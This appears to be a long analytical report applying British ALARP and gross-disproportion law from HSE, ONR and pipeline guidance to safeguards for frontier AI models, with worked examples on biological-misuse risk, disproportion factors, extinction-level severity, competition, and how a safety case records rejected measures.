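HSE's benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million, which it took from the figure the government used to appraise new roads. UKOPA's unofficial update raises this to about £2.5 million for 2025, adjusting only for retail prices, and UKOPA tells pipeline operators to treat it as a minimum. HSE also expects the value to rise with real income per head, because people value safety more as their living standards improve. The Department for Transport publishes its current values for preventing road casualties in the *TAG data book*.

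### What counts as a cost

ONR lets a duty holder count the cost of buying and installing a measure, the training it requires, and the profit lost while a plant is idle. A frontier developer could similarly count engineers' time, extra computing, and the profit lost when customers leave because a classifier keeps blocking their questions.

Only the cost that a measure adds counts towards its total. If a power station has to shut down for maintenance anyway and a safety upgrade makes the shutdown a week longer, the upgrade costs one week's output. Similarly, a developer that delays a release by 30 days for safety tests should count only ten of them if its servers would not have been ready for the other 20. HSE also subtracts any savings the measure produces. If a classifier for biological weapons also catches fraud, the developer should subtract the money this saves from the classifier's cost.

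Whether the duty holder can afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR applies the same standard to every duty holder regardless of size or resources, so a start-up short of cash cannot refuse a safeguard that a richer rival would have to adopt.

Losses to the public are harder to account for. If a delay keeps a useful model out of hospitals for three months, patients lose its benefits. ONR's guide counts only costs that the duty holder bears and excludes sacrifices outside its undertaking, so a developer applying it could count its own lost profit but not the patients' loss. This seems too narrow for a general-purpose technology. A charity that gives its model away loses no profit by withholding it, so withholding would appear to involve almost no sacrifice, however many people relied on the model. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's proposed test would at least include whether a measure might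 stop a desirable activity. Under the present guidance, a developer would do best to record public losses separately, so that a reviewer can see the conclusion with and without them.

Harm to the public counts, and it includes more than deaths. HSE includes evacuations and food bans that a measure would avoid, and ONR usually includes clean-up and wider social and economic damage. An epidemic would also fill hospitals and close schools, so counting only deaths understates the benefit of preventing an epidemic.

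The result also depends on how long the measure lasts. HSE spreads costs over an appraisal period to get a yearly average. Suppose a set of classifiers costs £30 million to build and £5 million a year to run. Over three years they cost an average of £15 million a year, but if the developer retires the model after one year and cannot reuse them, they cost £35 million for that year. A developer might therefore argue that its models are too short-lived to justify expensive safeguards. ONR accepts this kind of argument for ageing plants only where the closing date is irrevocably fixed. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot fix such a date, because other people will keep running their copies.

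HSE also gives less weight to costs and benefits that arise later. In guidance last updated in April 2023, it discounts costs by 3.5% a year and safety benefits by an effective 1.5%. Discounting makes little difference over the few years that a frontier model is in use.

### How large a disproportion is "gross"

No court has set a numerical threshold for gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. The best-known figures come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 for low risks and about 10 for high ones. HSE's nuclear inspectors took these figures as their starting point, and its inspectors of other major hazards used similar rules of thumb.

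UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline companies that have not settled on their own figure. The factor should never be below 1, because a lower factor would let a company refuse a measure worth more than it costs.

The factor rises with the risk, and HSE expects duty holders to consider both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident. For a frontier model, these can suggest very different factors. If a model is expected to cause ten deaths a year among 70 million people, the average person's yearly risk is 1 in 7 million. That is far below HSE's "broadly acceptable" level and suggests a factor of about 2. But if those ten deaths are the average from a small chance of 100,000 people dying at once, the severity suggests a factor of 10 or more. A developer that chose 2 based only on individual risk would be leaving out the severity that HSE expects it to consider.

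Economists have reason to be uneasy about any factor above 1. *ALARP* (Jones-Lee and Aven, 2011) sets out to resolve the apparent conflict between the principle and conventional social cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 10 and a value of £2 million per death prevented, the law can compel a company to spend £20 million to prevent one death, when the same money might prevent ten deaths elsewhere. This would be a strong objection if companies spent the money they saved on other people's safety, but they have no duty to do so. A high factor also gives some protection against bias in the company's own estimates, since the company gains by understating the benefit of a measure and overstating its cost.

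The UK government's promised definition of "grossly disproportionate" could change these numbers. The government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) says that any option it takes forward must maintain the current level of protection, which would be difficult to reconcile with a factor of 1. The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave little detail. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), the Taskforce's more radical proposal to replace the test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. Wangmo reported in September that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress.

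### Good practice comes first

A duty holder cannot use a cost-benefit ratio to justify ignoring relevant good practice. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for an ALARP decision and cannot be used to undermine existing standards. If regulators and informed peers expected every developer to screen requests for help with biological weapons, a developer could not justify omitting the screening by calculating that its classifiers would cost twelve times their benefit. It would have to show that another measure protected the public at least as well.

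The rule makes sense because an established practice usually draws on many firms' experience, while the calculation may depend on one firm's guess about a probability. ONR also does not let firms use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

Frontier AI developers have less established practice to rely on than operators of chemical works do, so they will more often have to calculate costs and risks. UKOPA (2006) noted in slides for a meeting that novel situations usually need some quantification, though an ALARP demonstration need not always contain numbers.

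### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented, and nobody can yet estimate such a probability for a real model with much confidence. A model without extra safeguards has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. At £2 million per death, the expected harm is:

10⁻⁴ × 100,000 × £2 million = £20 million a year

The developer considers three measures in turn and calculates what each adds to those above it. All the costs are yearly.

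| Measure | Expected harm before it | Share removed | Benefit | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | £20m | 50% | £10m | £15m | 1.5 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Vetted access | £10m | 30% | £3m | £12m | 4 | May refuse | Adopt |
| Delayed release | £7m | 20% | £1.4m | £2bn | About 1,430 | May refuse | May refuse |

The classifiers cost more than they are worth, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With a factor of 1, the developer could release the model without any of the three measures, unless good practice required them. With a factor of 3, it would have to add the classifiers, and with a factor of 10, it would also have to vet its users.

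The last row assumes that the developer has adopted vetted access. If it has refused, as it may at a factor of 3, the delay would remove 20% of £10 million rather than 20% of £7 million. The ratio would then be 1,000, and the developer could still refuse the delay.

HSE says that duty holders should test whether changing the uncertain inputs changes the verdict, especially when they use a calculation to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. The case against vetted access is weak because it fails this test easily. At a factor of 3, the developer may refuse the measure only while the ratio is above 3, and the ratio falls from 4 to 3 if the true probability of a pandemic is a third higher than the estimate. The outbreak's 100,000 deaths are valued at £200 billion, so if it also did £200 billion of economic damage, the ratio would halve to 2 and the developer would have to vet its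 users.

The refusal of the delay is much sturdier. At a factor of 10, the developer would have to have underestimated the probability by a factor of about 143 before the delay became compulsory. Errors of that size are possible with a hazard that has never occurred, and an error in the death toll would add to them:

| Yearly chance without safeguards | Deaths | Benefit of the delay | Cost ÷ benefit | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
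|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | £1.4m | About 1,430 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | £140m | About 14 | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | £1.4bn | About 1.4 | Adopt | Adopt |

The cost of the delay is £2 billion in every row. Two changed guesses turn it from an extravagance into a legal minimum.

In the middle row, the decision could depend on the choice of factor, because a ratio of 14 justifies refusing the measure at a factor of 10 but not at 20. Even with classifiers and vetted access, however, the yearly chance of the outbreak would be about 1 in 290, well above HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for major industrial accidents. If a regulator applied a similar limit to AI, the developer could not use the ratio to justify releasing the model, whatever the factor.

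### Order, bundles and parts

The developer could have started with vetted access instead of classifiers. Vetted access would then remove 30% of the original £20 million risk, a benefit of £6 million at a cost of £12 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit would be 2. The classifiers would halve the remaining £14 million, a benefit of £7 million at a cost of £15 million, for a ratio of about 2.1. At a factor of 3, the developer would have to adopt both measures, because both ratios are below 3.

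So a developer that starts with classifiers may refuse to vet its users, while one that starts with vetting must do both, although the costs and effects are the same. Not vetting leaves 1.5 more expected deaths a year. Neither HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis nor ONR's guide specifies the order in which to do the calculations. ONR comes closest, because its inspectors look for a process that starts from the safest option, and it expects the duty holder to choose the safest option or combination that is reasonably practicable.

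That wording favours adopting both measures. Together they cost £27 million and remove £13 million of expected harm, a ratio of about 2.1, so their cost is not grossly disproportionate at a factor of 3. A developer could correctly reply that once the classifiers are running, vetting costs £12 million for a benefit of £3 million, a ratio of 4. The developer should report both calculations. When the result depends on the order in which the measures are assessed, the safer reading of the law is to adopt both, because the duty holder has to prove gross disproportion and has shown it for only one order.

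The percentages may also depend on the order in which the measures are added. The example assumes that vetting removes 30% of whatever risk is left, but it removes much less if it mainly turns away people whom the classifiers would have stopped anyway. The developer therefore needs to test the measures together as well as separately.

Bundling measures gives more room for abuse. A developer that disliked classifiers could package them with the delay. The package would cost £2.015 billion and remove £12 million of expected harm, a ratio of about 168. The developer could then reject the package even at a factor of 100, and so avoid using the classifiers, although their own ratio is 1.5. Someone who wanted to push through a poor measure could attach it to a good one. A reviewer should ask for the cost and benefit of each part, and accept a bundle only if the parts don't work separately. For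 example, it is fair to bundle a delay with the testers who will use it, because a delay without testing finds no faults.

A developer may have to accept part of a measure even when it can refuse the whole. Suppose the delay in the middle row of the last table, which has a ratio of 14, lasts 90 days. The testers find the worst faults early, so the first ten days remove 15% of the remaining harm, out of the 20% that the full delay would remove. If each day costs the same, those ten days cost about £222 million and are worth £105 million, a ratio of 2.1, so the developer must accept them at a factor of 3. The other 80 days have a ratio of about 51, and the developer may refuse them. ONR asks duty holders to consider partial options for this reason. A register that listed only the full 90-day delay would have left out the best option.

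### The arithmetic at a strict threshold

Buhl and colleagues give an example threshold of a 10⁻⁷ yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If a developer actually met this threshold and the event would kill exactly 1,000 people, the expected harm at £2 million per death would be £200 a year. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only £2,000 a year to remove the risk, so the developer could refuse almost any further safeguard.

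A threshold this strict can require more than ALARP does. Cutting the probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ would remove £1,800 of expected harm a year, so with a factor of 10 the British test would not require a developer to spend more than £18,000 on it. A developer that had promised to meet the threshold would have to make the reduction even if it cost £5 million, an expense it could refuse under ALARP alone.

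British nuclear inspectors may soon work in a similar way at very low levels of risk. ONR (2026) has proposed "Regulatory Focus Levels", such as a yearly radiation dose of 0.1 millisieverts to anyone outside a nuclear site. Once a site meets a level, inspectors should not seek further safety improvements. The levels would determine where inspectors spend their time, and ONR says they are not targets for duty holders. Under ONR's current guide, a site below such a level still has a legal duty to reduce its risk.

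A radiation dose is already a measure of how much harm a person may suffer. The AI threshold limits only a probability, and "at least 1,000 deaths" could mean a thousand or a billion:

| Deaths if the event happens | Expected harm at 10⁻⁷ a year | Most that a factor of 10 could require |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £200 | £2,000 |
| 100,000 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
| 10 million | £2m | £20m |
| 1 billion | £200m | £2bn |

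The developer meets the threshold in every row. In the first row it could refuse a safeguard that costs £3,000 a year, while in the last it might have to spend as much on a safeguard as the delay costs in the invented example.

The largest events can account for most of the expected harm even if they are less likely than smaller ones. Suppose that nine in ten of the events covered by the threshold would kill 1,000 people and one in ten would kill 10 million. The expected harm is then about £200,000 a year, a thousand times the figure for 1,000 deaths, and nearly all of it comes from the rarer event. A developer that uses the threshold to refuse further measures therefore has to estimate how many people the event would kill, which the threshold alone does not require.

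Pipeline engineers avoid this problem by drawing what UKOPA calls an FN curve, a graph of how often an accident might kill N or more people, for every N from one upwards. They then compare the curve with a limit that covers every size of accident. A frontier developer could do the same, but the limits for the largest events would be extremely demanding. To keep the expected harm from an event that killed 10 million people to £200 a year, the developer would have to show that the event's yearly chance was no more than 1 in 100 billion.

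## Catastrophic harm, unknown probabilities and competitors

A pipeline company considering thicker pipe knows roughly how many people live nearby and how often pipes burst, and it knows that no competitor will lay a thinner pipe alongside. A frontier developer's model, by contrast, might contribute to a catastrophe with no obvious upper limit, at a probability nobody can state with confidence, while a rival sells a similar model with fewer safeguards.

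### Infinite severity

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The paper offers ALARP as a way to ease this problem, since it lets a duty holder stop reducing risk when the effort or expense of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

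The arithmetic points the other way. Let S be the severity in money, Δp the amount by which a measure lowers the yearly probability, and d the disproportion factor. The developer may refuse the measure only if:

cost > d × Δp × S

If S is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any measure that lowers the probability at all, and no finite cost can exceed it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that helps, however slightly, including not deploying the model. It also could not rank these measures, because halving the risk and reducing it by a billionth would have the same infinite benefit. If withholding the model also carried a tiny chance of extinction, perhaps because the model could have helped to stop a pandemic, both sides would be infinite and could not be compared.

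In the paper's defence, ALARP focuses on how much one more measure would reduce the risk rather than on the total risk. That helps with ordinary harms, but it requires a finite value for the severity of the harm, which the paper does not give.

The crudest way to get one is to multiply. At £2 million per death prevented, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16 quadrillion (£1.6 × 10¹⁶). The duty then has limits, though they are very high for all but the smallest reductions in risk:

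| Reduction in the yearly chance of extinction | Benefit | Most that a factor of 10 could require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | £16bn | £160bn |
| 1 in a billion | £16m | £160m |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

The £16 quadrillion figure is uncertain because its value per death comes from road safety, and that value is weak evidence of what people would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know. HSE already doubled its value for deaths from cancer. It also acknowledged that nobody had agreed how to weight the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. Anyone who gives weight to those generations should treat £16 quadrillion as a minimum.

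### Extra weight for many deaths

HSE has tried several ways of giving more weight to accidents that kill many people at once, all designed for sites such as chemical works. One is a higher disproportion factor. The draft checklist summarised by UKOPA gives the example of an explosion that has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 and would kill 20 people and injure 240. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £8,200, so with a factor of 10 the company might have to spend about £82,000.

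In UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004), a member of the pipeline operators' risk group called the example trivial, because the money would not pay for any significant risk reduction on most buildings. The member also noticed that the example already applied the maximum factor at 20 deaths. The factor therefore could not rise any further for a disaster like Bhopal, where a gas leak from an Indian pesticide plant killed thousands in 1984, let alone for a pandemic.

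The same member also objected to one of HSE's screening tools, which raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.4, so an accident that killed 1,000 people counted as about 16,000 separate deaths. If an accident killed everyone on Earth, the formula would count each death about 9,000 times. The member complained that HSE's tools gave one large accident more weight than many small ones, although HSE officially treated them alike.

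HSE later moved away from the formula. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, says research had questioned this kind of weighting and tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths. It also describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in "purely" societal risk, where many people might die together although each person's risk is low, and of leaving operators to take cheap measures voluntarily. Much of the risk from AI misuse is of this kind, so a developer that relied on the old policy could have avoided much of the pressure to reduce it further.

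It is also unclear who should choose the weight. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* argues that society consists of groups whose concerns often conflict. Britain began licensing adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. The historic risk of death was low, but the government introduced licensing because a consultation showed that the public wanted it. Elected ministers can make such a choice and answer for it. An AI company has a much weaker claim to decide how averse everyone else should be to extinction.

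### A limit before any weighing

The British framework rules out the most extreme risks before anyone compares costs. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". For example, HSE says its inspectors would not license a reactor in Britain of the type used at Chernobyl, because a loss of liquid coolant can speed up the nuclear reaction. HSE's withdrawn chemical guidance states that operators must reduce risks above the limit almost regardless of cost. This would imply a very high or infinite disproportion factor, although cost-benefit analysis does not really apply there.

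Setting a limit for extinction is harder, because two of HSE's figures lead to very different answers. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the event. HSE's limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which would allow about a 1% chance of extinction per century. The Canvey Island limit is 1 in 5,000 a year for fifty deaths, and HSE assumed for chemical sites that ten times as many deaths called for a tenth of the frequency. Extending the Canvey Island limit to 8 billion deaths on that assumption gives a much stricter limit of 1 in 800 billion a year.

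Few people would accept the first figure, and no developer could demonstrate the second. HSE doubted that the Canvey criterion was suitable even for a burst dam, so extending it this far is only an illustration. A ban that applied "however small the likelihood" would forbid any activity for which someone could imagine a route to extinction. HSE reports the criticism that absolute limits can lead to decisions based on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

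The most workable arrangement is probably for a public authority to set a limit on the risk from credible routes to catastrophe, though it would still need some idea of how likely catastrophe is. Below that limit, catastrophic harm would be given a finite weight against the burden of preventing it.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce only "a very broad plausible range". It recommends wide safety margins and qualitative assessment alongside the estimates.

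Collman and colleagues think that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's level of understanding. Companies that continue to build more capable models presumably think the chance is far lower, but the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed, the latest from March 2025, did not provide for estimating it. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate even if it is a guess. They note that NASA frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

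An ALARP decision can sometimes survive this disagreement, because the developer needs to know only whether the probability is above the point at which the measure becomes compulsory:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (d × share of risk removed × S)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs £1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk of extinction. If d is 10 and S is £16 quadrillion, the break-even probability is 1 in 1.6 million a year. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 should both conclude that the developer must adopt the measure, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

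They would agree even if d were 1, which makes the break-even probability 1 in 160,000. The conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Jones-Lee and Aven set out to resolve, therefore matters less here than it does for a factory. The weak point is the assumption that the measure removes 1% of the risk. If it removed only 0.001%, the break-even probability with d at 10 would rise to 1 in 1,600, and the two people would reach opposite conclusions.

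### How British regulators handle uncertainty

HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what influences a risk but cannot say how likely or severe the harm is, from ignorance, where they have missed an influence. To address ignorance, HSE recommends consulting many disciplines and publishing the reasoning early, so that outsiders can find the gaps. Where experts hold rival theories that nobody can test, HSE says confidence depends on how the assessor chose the experts and managed their bias. A panel of a developer's own staff, convened shortly before a launch, would do badly by that standard.

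HSE invokes the precautionary principle when empirical evidence or a plausible causal explanation gives good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, but the science is too uncertain for a normal assessment. Assessors then work from a credible scenario. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, they assume that it does and impose strict controls. A regulator could similarly assume that a model that gives expert-level answers about viruses would help a capable amateur, and ask what the developer should do about it.

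HSE allows an assessment to assume anything from a "most likely" worst case to the worst case possible, depending on the uncertainty. For advanced AI, someone will always propose extinction as the worst case possible, and assuming it without a credible account of how it could happen would make almost every measure compulsory. A developer that assumes a milder case should explain which step towards the worse case it thinks would fail.

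HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazards, says that a company should adopt "prima-facie reasonable" measures when uncertainty is large or the worst case is severe enough. Inspectors should apply the precautionary principle when the evidence is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure confidently. Under this approach, an AI developer could not refuse a sensible safeguard because nobody had proved the danger.

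The UKOPA checklist adds a numerical version of this rule. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the extreme value, a ratio of cost to benefit that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable. If a probability is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and the disproportion factor is 10, the cost would have to be more than 10,000 times the benefit to provide such evidence. The delayed release in the earlier invented example has a ratio of about 1,430, which would be too low.

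Good test results are limited evidence of safety. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. Similarly, Collman and colleagues argue that AI evaluations show only the minimum a model can do, because later users may find ways to get more out of it.

### Whether words are enough

A demonstration can be qualitative. In 1993 HSE studied the annual fair in Pinner, near London, which drew about 50,000 people into narrow streets full of large rides. Its staff watched the fair being set up, run and dismantled, compared it with similar events, and rated the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers changed the layout and procedures, and HSE found significant improvements the next year.

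In its chemical guidance, HSE likewise accepts a qualitative list of further measures and reasons, in words or numbers, for rejecting them, but it expects more quantification as the risk approaches the intolerable limit. This is difficult for frontier AI developers, who have the least data on the risks that most need quantifying.

Pinner was also an easy case, since straightforward changes were available and nobody had to justify refusing an expensive one. An argument without numbers is often enough to show that a safeguard is worth having, but it is less convincing when a developer uses it to reject one, especially if the harm could be catastrophic. The developer could at least state the break-even probability and explain why it believes the true probability is lower.

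### When a rival's model is already available

Developers can argue that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a template for such arguments about marginal risk. Raman and colleagues recommend judging whether an increase in risk is "minimal" or "substantial" against an appropriate base case.

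This argument has some merit. In the earlier example, classifiers cost £15 million a year and prevented £10 million of harm. If four-fifths of the people they blocked would succeed with a rival's model instead, the classifiers would prevent only £2 million of harm, and the ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 1.5 to 7.5. The developer could then reject the classifiers if the disproportion factor were 3, but not if it were 10.

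British guidance gives the argument limited support. HSE discusses a railway operator that suspects higher fares would push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous than trains. The operator does not have to consider this risk, because it does not control how people travel, though HSE thinks the government could properly consider it. HSE applies the same limit when a measure moves risk from one group to another. If a company replaces a bulk tank with drums, it protects its neighbours but endangers the workers who change the drums. The company must count the danger to those workers only to the extent that it controls that danger.

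By analogy, a developer would count all the harm that its own model stops causing, and the rival would be responsible for harm from the rival's model. The analogy is imperfect because HSE was deciding which risks an operator has to consider, not whether an operator may count harm as prevented when it will happen anyway. A court could reasonably hold that a measure that saves nobody has no benefit.

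The base case can also rise with each release. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by a "minimal" 10% over the previous one, the risk ends up 2.6 times as high, even though every developer truthfully reported a small increase. It also matters whether the rival's model already exists, because a reviewer can check published weights, whereas a prediction that someone will soon publish them may serve only to excuse the developer that publishes first.

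### Lost sales and market position

Lost income counts as a cost, within limits. *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2016), from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, lets a company include continuing losses of revenue, for example if a safety measure slows its trains.

Delay is different because it may only postpone income. Under UKOPA's checklist, oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform is not lost production. The operator can count the interest on the postponed income and some extra running costs. Suppose the £2 billion lost to the delayed release in the earlier example was instead profit that arrived 90 days late. At 3.5% a year, the interest would be about £17 million. The ratio of cost to benefit would fall from about 1,430 to about 12, only just above a factor of 10.

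A developer would answer that its models age quickly. The checklist treats production as deferred only if the plant's life depends on operating time rather than calendar time. If a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, 90 days of sales are permanently lost. But if the developer would also postpone the successor by 90 days, most of the income is only delayed. Customers who sign long contracts with a rival during the delay are a real loss, and the developer should provide evidence of them.

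The guidance is less clear about market position, such as the advantage of being first. It mentions market share only as something a company might lose after an accident, and HSE would not require the company to consider that loss. *Edwards* defines the sacrifice as "money, time or trouble", and permanently losing customers means losing money. But HSE ignores what a company can afford, so that all duty holders compete on equal terms, and it does not let possible profits that depend on the state of the market reduce the cost of a measure. Counting speculative losses from safety while excluding speculative gains would be odd. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, so a developer should show the calculation with and without the loss of market position.

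Some developers go further and argue that having a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer. Collman and colleagues report that one of the main justifications for founding Anthropic was that its research would improve understanding of AI and its risks. They accept that it has, but found no published analysis weighing the resulting reduction in risk against the risk the company creates. A developer that wants to count its market position as a safety benefit needs that analysis.

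### Benefits to everyone else

British guidance is stricter about losses to third parties. ONR's guide would exclude the loss to patients who can no longer use a useful model, and ORR excludes the inconvenience a safety measure causes passengers unless the railway company compensates them.

The excluded benefits can be large. HSE points out that electricity kills several people a year in Britain but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. It would be absurd to decide whether Britain should have electricity using a rule that ignored the lives it saves.

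In Britain, public bodies consider the benefits of an activity, while the company carrying it out considers the cost of each precaution. When HSE considered the safety of nuclear power stations, it left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power. When HSE regulates, it counts the loss of choice to consumers if it bans a product. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* also takes a broad view, which includes how much society wants to devote to reducing risk.

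This division works badly for a model that no public body has approved, because the benefits may never be weighed. But if the developer weighs them and may count every disease its model might cure, it can claim benefits large enough to justify rejecting any safeguard, just as assuming infinite severity would justify requiring any safeguard. A reasonable compromise follows from HSE's rule on transferred risk. If a hospital already relies on a model and the developer withdraws it, the developer should count the resulting danger to patients, because it controls that danger. A public authority would judge hoped-for cures separately.

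### Measures that no firm will take alone

Competition can make a worthwhile measure look useless to every company. For example, two developers' models might help the same criminals do £20 million of harm a year, and a safeguard might cost each developer £5 million a year. If only one adopts it, the criminals use the other model and the harm continues, so each developer can show that its own safeguard prevents nothing. If both adopt it, they spend £10 million a year and prevent £20 million of harm, which would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

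The statutory duty falls on each company separately, so a joint measure may not appear on any company's options register. Developers could record which measures they would take if their rivals did the same. A regulator could then see which measures are failing only for lack of coordination, and a company would find it awkward to oppose a common rule after writing that it would accept one.

HSE gives the need for a level playing field as one reason to make regulations instead of relying on guidance. It prefers approved codes of practice where technology is changing quickly, because companies can use other methods that work equally well, but it thinks such codes suit well-organised, fairly uniform industries. Frontier AI technology changes quickly, but some developers keep their models on their own servers and others publish the weights, so a code that suits one group may be useless for the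 other. A binding rule would probably work better for a shared delay before release, because a single exception could defeat the purpose.

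## Writing the demonstration and reviewing it

A developer can fill in an options register, estimate the cost of every measure on it, and still argue in its safety case only that the risk is below a threshold. The register matters to the argument only if the safety case makes a claim that depends on it, such as that the risk is ALARP. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) says that part of a safety case's purpose is to document that all identified risks are tolerable and ALARP.

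Different people may judge whether risk is ALARP and whether the residual risk is acceptable. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a licence applicant demonstrates ALARP in its safety case, and the regulator separately decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If no regulator sets a risk limit for a frontier model, the developer has to explain in its safety case who chose the limit and why anyone else should accept it.

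### The claim tree

For biological misuse, the top claim might be "The risk that this model, running on our servers with these safeguards, helps someone cause an outbreak is tolerable and ALARP." The wording is deliberately narrow. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* calls it unrealistic to argue that an aircraft is safe for every use in every environment. One type of aircraft may have several safety cases, including one for test flights. A developer could likewise write one case for its own staff's use of a new model and another for public release.

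Five claims support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is below the limit | The route to harm, capability tests, safeguard tests, and a risk estimate with its range | The top of the range is above the limit |
| The developer meets relevant good practice | A dated list of what peers and official bodies expect, and proof that each control works in the released product | A control exists only on paper |
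| The search for further measures was adequate | Every version of the options register, the names of the people consulted, and outsiders' suggestions | A critic names a cheap measure that nobody listed |
| Each rejected measure would be grossly disproportionate | A separate branch for each measure, with its effect, cost and margin for error | The developer costed a needlessly burdensome version or guessed the effect |
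| The developer will reopen the decision on stated triggers | Written triggers, a named person watching each one, and a record of past reviews | A trigger has already occurred and nobody acted |

The first claim is the hardest to support for a catastrophic risk. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) requires the margin between the estimated risk and the limit to be significantly larger than any uncertainty in the estimate. If a developer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, an estimate of a tenth of the limit doesn't establish the claim. The developer should say so and take a precautionary approach, because the other four claims cannot substitute for the first.

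No search for further safety measures can prove that none remain. As a practical stopping point, HSE told its major-hazard inspectors that risks are ALARP if neither they nor the operator can identify a further measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This test works only if someone outside the company is looking for such measures. An AI developer without an inspector could ask outside testers and known critics what they would add, and record every answer.

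The fourth claim needs a separate argument for each rejected measure. Writing "Every rejected measure is grossly disproportionate: see register" would repeat a fault that Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, warned about in diagrams. These diagrams claim that engineers have acceptably dealt with every hazard, then refer the reader to a hazard log, where the argument turns out to be less straightforward.

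The evidence also has to include what people do. In the manual's example, pilots' logbooks help show that crews have flown recently enough to be safe, but only if supervisors check the logbooks each month. Similarly, a log of conversations flagged by a classifier is evidence of a working safeguard only if someone reads it and acts on it.

### One rejected measure, written out

Suppose a developer already runs classifiers and vets anyone who asks about sensitive biology, which leaves expected harm of £7 million a year. It has decided not to check the identity of every user. With invented figures, the branch could read as follows:

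1. Checking every user's identity would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.
2. The checks would remove at most 5% of the remaining risk, worth £350,000 a year. Of the accounts we banned last year for seeking dangerous biological help, 95% had already triggered vetting, so universal checks would have added something only for the other 5%.
3. The checks would cost £40 million a year. A supplier quoted £10 million, and a trial in one country suggests that we would lose £30 million in profit from customers who left.
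4. The cost is about 114 times the benefit. We use a disproportion factor of 10 because an outbreak could kill 100,000 people. The refusal therefore stands unless the checks would remove more than 57% of the remaining risk.
5. We considered checking only telephone numbers, which has its own entry in the register.
6. We will reopen this decision if the full cost falls below £3.5 million a year, if a similar company adopts universal checks, or if testers obtain dangerous help without triggering vetting.
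7. The head of product made this decision on 3 March, before the main training run. The head of biosecurity agreed, and a written note of the discussion is in the register.

A reviewer should check the second step first. The banned accounts include only people the developer caught, and people who avoided vetting may also have avoided detection. Testers could try to get dangerous help without raising any topic that triggers vetting. If their success suggested that the checks would remove 50% of the remaining risk instead of 5%, the refusal would still be justified, but only narrowly. The developer has stated how far off its estimate can be without changing the decision, so the reviewer knows what result would overturn it.

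### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case in a review published in 2009.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the case, and a project team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss.

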